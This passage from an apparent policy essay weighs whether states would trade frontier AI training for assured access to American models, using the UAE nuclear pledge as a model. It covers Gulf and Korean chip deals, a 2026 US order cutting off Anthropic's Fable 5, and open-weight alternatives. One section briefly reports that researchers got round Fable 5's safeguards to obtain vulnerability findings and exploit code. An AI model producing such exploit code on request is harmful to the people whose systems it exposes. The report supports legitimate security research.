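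Access to a model can also help a customer copy it, whereas using reactor fuel does not help a customer build a centrifuge. A customer can collect a model's answers and train another model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. The imitation may be less capable, but training it can take far fewer operations than training the original, so it can stay below a compute threshold. If the supplier sent the weights, the customer could copy them outright or retrain the model for forbidden purposes. Belfield replies that inspectors could monitor the licensed companies, as the IAEA monitors power stations to prevent the diversion of fuel. Inspectors would find copied weights harder to detect than stolen fuel, because copying a file leaves nothing missing from the accounts.

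A capable model could also help its users do AI research, so a supplier that sold access to one might be helping its customer do the work it had promised not to do. Scher and colleagues warn that once models can automate much of AI development, governments will have to control the use of models as well as their training. In August 2025 they thought it was not obvious that existing models could do this, but that judgment is now more than a year old and the field moves quickly.

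Frontier AI may also matter far more to an economy than enrichment. In an economy of $500 billion, roughly the size of the Emirates', one extra percentage point of growth adds $5 billion in the first year, about 35 times the cost of a year's enrichment for Barakah at 2025 prices. Finke assumes that governments will expect unrestricted AI development to raise growth substantially for a long time. If they do, a pledge that cut a country off from those gains would be far more expensive than Article 7.

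A government that gives up training AI models still keeps some of the gains from AI, just as the Emirates kept nuclear electricity after giving up enrichment. It loses the difference between what it would have earned with its own models and what it can earn with someone else's. That difference could be small if the supplier offered its best models promptly at a fair price, and very large if the supplier offered old ones or threatened to cut off access in order to win other disputes.

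Scher and colleagues answer the economic objection by arguing that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify forgoing the gains, and their treaty would leave existing models and specialised systems in use. The risk of extinction is a reason for everyone to halt, but it gives a customer little reason to stop while its supplier continues, since the supplier could cause the same catastrophe. Belfield expects that only the richest companies and states will be able to afford frontier training anyway, so most countries would gain from sharing a project or importing chips under agreed rules.

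If he is right about cost, most governments could sign an AI pledge without losing much, but a supplier would have little reason to offer them anything in return. The pledge would be worth seeking from the few states that have the money and electricity to build frontier AI and lack only the chips. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip importers that could resent limits on their supply.

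## What states have accepted in AI deals, and how secure their access is

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia secured promises of advanced American chips in 2025. In return, they promised to protect the technology and to invest in the United States, but neither is known to have given up training its own frontier models. South Korea bought chips partly to train national models.

### What the Emirates promised

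During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced an AI partnership. The published text, the Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is four paragraphs long. The United States agreed to "facilitate" cooperation, including a 1-gigawatt data centre that would be part of a 5-gigawatt campus. At full size, the campus would need nearly as much power as the four Barakah reactors produce, and it would have to meet American security standards. The governments would also make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States, and would set up a working group within 30 days.

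G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, is building the campus and will operate it with American companies. The Emirates also undertook to prevent diversion, in which unauthorised users get chips or access to them, according to a longer announcement from the Commerce Department. The White House said the Emirates would also pay for American data centres at least as large and powerful as their own and bring their national security rules closer to American ones, according to *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. Reuters' sources said the Emirates might be allowed to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year.

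The Emirates present this deal as a successor to the nuclear one. Their ambassador in Washington promised audits, outside checks and oversight by both governments, and compared these measures to the safeguards on the nuclear programme (Al Otaiba, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*). The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* calls the partnership the "gold standard" for AI cooperation. The nuclear agreement earned that name because the Emirates pledged to forgo enrichment, but the published terms of the AI deal contain no comparable pledge. Abu Dhabi already has its own family of models, Falcon, and G42 is widely understood to want to train models on the new infrastructure (Leicht, *The Future of AI Export Deals*).

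The Emirates have nevertheless accepted close monitoring. G42 is testing a system that uses cryptography to track every job on its clusters and shows American officials in real time who is using the chips. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, calls it a voluntary framework. The system is meant to catch unauthorised users, but if it also recorded what each job did, it could help verify a promise not to train large models.

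In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which administers export controls within the Commerce Department, moved the Emirates into the group of countries with the most favourable treatment. The new licence exceptions apply only to recipients that the bureau has approved by name, according to the National Law Review (2026), so some press reports were wrong to say that the Emirates would no longer need licences for advanced computing hardware. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes the same arrangement for advanced chips.

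Approval by name works somewhat like consent rights in a 123 agreement. If G42 began to train a model that worried Washington, American officials could not accuse it of breaking a promise, but they could refuse its next shipment of chips. This power makes a formal pledge less urgent for the United States, though it would give Washington much less control over the chips already in Abu Dhabi.

American promises to the Emirates are less specific. The working group that was due within 30 days held its first interagency meeting on 26 March 2026, ten months after the announcement. American officials said at the meeting that their commitments were "ironclad", according to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*. The commitments included continued access to chips as long as the Emirates could show they were following the security rules. The published framework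 does not provide for notice, compensation or arbitration if the United States withdraws its commitments.

### What Saudi Arabia and South Korea accepted

Saudi Arabia got its AI deal on 18 November 2025, the same day it signed the joint declaration on nuclear cooperation. AGSI quotes the White House as saying the AI memorandum would give the kingdom "access to world-leading American systems" while protecting American technology from foreign influence. Kelley reported that the White House had no further details when asked. On 19 November, the two foreign ministers signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership that covers the supply of advanced chips. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’* lists land and energy among the advantages the kingdom brings.

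Saudi Arabia also raised its promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to nearly $1 trillion, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Strengthening the U.S. – Saudi Arabia Partnership*. That money is for infrastructure, technology and industry in general, so it isn't all payment for chips.

Al Majalla's *The full list of Saudi–US deals clinched in Washington* shows how much computing power the kingdom wants. Humain, a state-owned AI company, plans a data centre with AMD and Cisco that would start at 100 megawatts and could grow to 1 gigawatt. It also has a 500-megawatt project with Nvidia and a 2-gigawatt one with Luma AI, an American developer. Saudi Arabia has an Arabic model, ALLaM, and the public descriptions of these deals mention no limit on training a larger one.

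South Korea went further and made training a national goal. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams to build foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others can adapt. That October Nvidia announced that the government and four Korean companies would deploy more than 260,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia also offered software and data for the national models. An American supplier was thus helping a customer do what an AI gold standard would forbid. South Korea and the Emirates both belong to Pax Silica, a State Department initiative on the supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals.

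| State | What it promised or paid | What it gets | Known promise not to train frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Security rules, no diversion, investment in American data centres | Chips for approved companies, a 5-gigawatt campus | None |
| Saudi Arabia | Protection of American technology, investment in the United States | Chips and American AI systems | None |
| South Korea | Mainly the price of the chips | Chips, and help with its national models | None |

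It seems unlikely that the full Saudi memorandum contains an unannounced promise, since both governments publicised the deals heavily and the Trump administration would have had good reason to advertise such a concession.

### Why Washington did not ask for a pledge

The United States wants to sell as much AI as it can. Its American AI Exports Program offers foreign governments packages that combine data centres, models, security and applications, and these can include the partner country's leading AI companies. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, presented the idea at a summit in India in February 2026. He told governments that they could have "sovereign infrastructure, sovereign data, sovereign models, and sovereign policies" by adopting American technology while their own companies caught up. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*,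 an essay on his speech and later statements, explains that he thinks a country can be sovereign without making its own chips or training its own frontier model.

On 23 June, Helberg more bluntly called digital sovereignty a trap. He argued that countries that tried to own their chips, data and models would produce small copies of last year's breakthroughs and fall a generation behind. He wanted them to join coalitions such as Pax Silica and invent something new.

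American officials have similarly told customers for decades that buying reactor fuel is cheaper than making it. The advice on AI is not binding, so a government can train its own models instead of importing them and still buy American chips. Not asking for a promise may also be good tactics, since American requests for the nuclear pledge apparently made some governments more interested in enrichment.

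The essay mainly criticizes Kratsios and Helberg for not explaining what would stop the United States from withdrawing the technology later. The Commerce Department had withdrawn two models eleven days before Helberg spoke.

### The order of 12 June 2026

The American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

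Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The law firm Spencer Fane says in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

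Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the order, wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow, and that the same standard would stop almost every new model from any company. It later reported that every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including several of its own older models and Kimi K2.7, from China's Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if the result is right, the order cut off allied governments and hundreds of millions of customers without denying a hostile intelligence service this ability.

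Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June for the evidence, the criteria for restoring access and the name of the person who would decide (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restrictions on Mythos 5, and a group of American organisations that protect critical infrastructure regained access. The same day, another AI developer, at the government's request, released its new models first to a small group of trusted partners, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

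Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 18 days offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless requests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most capable models, quick reports on serious flaws, and computing power for government testing. Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government at the end of June.

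The agreement between the company and the government may not last. Lutnick warned in his letter that the controls could return if "circumstances change", according to the Tunisian technology site Noqta (2026). In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the agreement a fragile truce.

### Whether using a model from abroad is an export

The order was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the Commerce Department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China, but never one this broad.

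Mayer Brown sets out the two legal powers Lutnick relied on. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence users in listed countries such as China and Russia. The regulation does not fit the order well, because Lutnick applied the licence requirement to every foreign person, including citizens of American allies.

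The harder legal question is whether Anthropic exports anything when someone abroad uses its model, since the user receives answers while the weights stay on the company's computers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security advised companies that remote use of software was not an export if the provider did not transfer the underlying technology. A bill before Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests its supporters think it lacks that power now.

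The department could argue that a user can extract the technology by distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. An engineer can also reconstruct a program's source code from its executable version, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export of the source code.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the courts may never decide the case because the government has withdrawn the order. The legal uncertainty is bad for foreign governments whether or not the courts rule. The order stopped the service the same evening even though its legal basis was doubtful, and a court victory months later would not have made up for the weeks without access.

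### How a model cut-off differs from a missed fuel delivery

When fuel deliveries stop, a reactor that refuels every 18 months has, on average, about nine months left before its next refuelling, and the operator may have fuel in store. Fable 5's users had a few hours at most. Leicht, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, explains in *Import Imperatives* that a country cannot stockpile AI capability. A model's answers are useful only when somebody needs them, and each one takes computing power at that moment.

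But AI customers can sometimes switch suppliers faster than reactor operators, because a company can often send its requests to a different model the same day. Fable 5's users still had Anthropic's older models and those of its competitors. They would have been much worse off if the government had restricted every American frontier model at once. A customer who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI still depends on the US government, whereas the Emirates buy enrichment from companies in several countries.

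How exposed a country is also depends on what it has imported.

| What the customer has | How quickly Washington could act | What the customer could still use |
|---|---|---|
| Remote use of an American model | Within hours | Other models, if they are good enough |
| An American model that an American company runs in the customer's country | Probably within hours or days | The building, and perhaps the chips |
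| Its own American chips | It can stop new deliveries at once | Existing chips, for a few years |
| An open-weight model on its own chips | It cannot recall the model | The model and the existing chips |
| Reactor fuel | It can stop American deliveries at once | Fuel in the reactor, stocks and other suppliers |

The "ironclad" American commitment of March 2026 concerned chips, and it did not prevent Emirati users from losing access to Fable 5 three months later. Chips on Emirati soil are more secure than remote access and can serve as a reserve, particularly if their owner can run a model that can be used without an American company's permission.

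### Assured access and the obstacles to it

Five days after the order, researchers from Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment held a workshop on what foreign governments want from AI. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, their memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, suggests that the United States could offer assured access to frontier AI in exchange for commitments on safety and security. Many countries could meet most of their needs with cheaper models, but might still want the best ones for a few demanding tasks.

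The June order worsened the first of the memo's three obstacles, which is that many governments do not regard the United States as a credible long-term partner. They saw the order mainly as proof that Washington held a "kill switch" and paid less attention to the dangerous abilities that had prompted it. Governments that do not trust an assurance want some way to retaliate if the supplier breaks it.

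The second obstacle is that few countries have the means to retaliate. The memo mentions India's data and Brazil's energy as things the United States wants. The Gulf states have money and energy, and South Korea makes memory chips that American AI companies need. A poorer country with none of these would have to rely on American goodwill. Even a customer with leverage may be able to use it only once, because the supplier will then look for alternatives.

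Governments also disagree about the risks. Many worry more about jobs, dependence and foreign companies profiting from their data than about catastrophic misuse of AI. They might readily sign a safety commitment because it seems to require little of them, and then put little effort into enforcing it. The nuclear pledge had the advantage that the Emirates' neighbours already feared enrichment.

A useful assurance would have to limit what American officials can do. It could require notice before a cut-off, list the permitted reasons, and exempt approved foreign institutions, much as the letter of 26 June exempted trusted partners. An emergency exception would be hard to avoid, because no government will promise to keep supplying a model that someone is using to attack its power grid. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* accepts that the United States should be free to stop supplying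 a country that becomes an adversary. But an exception for any security concern would have allowed the June order, so negotiators would have to define the emergency narrowly. A statute would also be better than a presidential promise, because existing law let Lutnick act without a vote in Congress.

### Importing AI without depending on one supplier

Leicht thinks most governments should import frontier AI and protect themselves through their contracts. *Import Imperatives*, written before the June order, describes three risks. A supplier might raise its prices or sell a weaker version, which a customer can resist by making sure it can switch to another company's model. A supplier short of chips might ration foreign customers to serve its own market, so the customer should have contracts with data centres in several countries. A supplier might also cut off access altogether, so Leicht recommends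 secure domestic data centres for national security work and a less capable model from a close ally, such as one made by the French company Mistral.

He doubts that a national champion can do more than that. A government that has spent a few hundred million dollars on its own "frontier" project may delay import deals while it waits for results, or force its businesses to use the inferior local model. South Korea's programme carries this risk, though the country has also bought American chips and has not had to choose between the two approaches.

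His advice fits the order of June 2026 fairly well. A company with a contract for Fable 5 alone would have had no replacement ready, while one that had already tested a second model could have moved its work that evening. But even a good contract would not have kept Fable 5 running, because the order bound Anthropic regardless of what it had promised its customers.

### Open-weight models and Chinese suppliers

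A supplier's offer is worth less if the customer already has a good substitute. Researchers disagree about how far open-weight models, one possible substitute, trail the best closed ones. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published at Oxford, puts the gap at more than six months in one passage, but says in another that some open models nearly match closed ones in certain abilities, with a lag of three months. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence institute RUSI, doubts the evidence for such figures but agrees that the gap has narrowed sharply, including on tests of hacking skill.

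A simple formula shows how substitutes and unreliable supply work together. Let F be the yearly value to a country of using frontier models, and B the value of using the best open-weight ones. Let p be the chance of a cut-off at the start of the year, and S the cost of the disruption. The offer is then worth

V = (1 − p)(F − B) − pS

Suppose F is $10 billion and S is $3 billion.

| Value of open-weight models (B) | Offer's value if supply is certain | Offer's value with a 20 percent chance of a cut-off |
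|---|---|---|
| $4 billion | $6 billion | $4.2 billion |
| $8 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |

The same 20 percent risk removes 30 percent of the offer's value when open-weight models are poor and half of it when they are good. A supplier with close competitors therefore has more reason to be reliable. It also has less to offer in return for a promise not to train, because the customer weighs V against what it would give up by making the pledge.

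Many open-weight models come from China. Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and Singapore's national programme builds on it. RUSI expects more countries to turn to such models if the United States keeps restricting access to American ones. Neither the Chinese nor the US government can switch off a copy that a country already has, so a Chinese open-weight model can be a more dependable fallback than a contract with an American company.

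The supply of new open models is less certain. Leicht asks whether China will keep publishing its best models once other countries depend on them. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to oppose publication when open models become dangerous enough. The June order supports their prediction for American companies, since a government that restricts remote use of a model is unlikely to welcome publication of the model's weights. If publication stopped, a country that relied on open models would be left with an old one that fell further behind each month.

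The Gulf states also have less freedom to use Chinese suppliers than their wealth suggests. The Emirati ambassador has said his country is "not hedging", and its access to American chips depends on keeping them away from unauthorised users. Running a downloaded Chinese model on those chips does not necessarily break that rule, but the Emirates could lose their favourable treatment if they bought Chinese chips or shared a data centre with a Chinese company. The United States therefore has a greater advantage in chips than in models, and customers can also use chips for training.

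### Building a frontier model together

Countries that want to avoid both dependence and an outdated model could pool their resources. Abecassis and colleagues compare the options of importing closed models, adopting open ones, supporting national champions and forming a multinational partnership. They favour a partnership that follows the example of the aircraft maker Airbus. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so several countries can share a cost that none could afford alone. They also note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

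The partners would start far behind the United States, which in October 2025 had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 H100 chips. The other members of the G7 had 79,000 between them. The European Union plans five large sites with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. The memo projects that in 2028 the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the leading cluster $20.6 billion. It argues, however, that the partners could spend less than the leaders by choosing their methods well.

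Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, written just after the June order, estimates a much higher cost of about $500 billion over four years. More than half would pay for about 3 million of Nvidia's recent Blackwell-class chips and the data centres for them, which would need 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. Another $25 billion would buy existing companies for their staff and technology. His estimate is higher because he includes failed experiments, coding systems that help researchers and the later stages of training, as well as the final run. He warns that his numbers could be far off, and invites readers to treat the essay either as a plan or as proof that the idea is absurd.

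Leicht's estimate is the better guide to the cost of staying at the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues themselves expect that the partners would need to invest significantly more as the leaders advance. Five European sites with 100,000 chips each would have only a sixth of the chips Leicht thinks necessary. At $125 billion a year, the project would cost about a quarter of the Emirates' economic output, but a much smaller share of Europe's.

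The Emirates could have enough hardware to try developing frontier AI alone. Their planned campus is about the size Leicht describes, and at 500,000 chips a year they could import 3 million in six years. But they will share the campus with American companies, need American approval for each recipient of the chips, and would still have to find the researchers.

A joint project would also have to survive American pressure. Leicht proposes starting with the European Union, Canada and Australia. He doubts that South Korea, Japan or the United Kingdom would reliably join, because they depend on the United States for their security. He expects Washington to approach members one at a time, perhaps offering the United Kingdom large data centres and a broad exemption from export controls if it left. Such an offer would be closer to the Emirati nuclear bargain than any AI deal signed so far, because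 a government would give up its share in a frontier programme in exchange for access to American technology.
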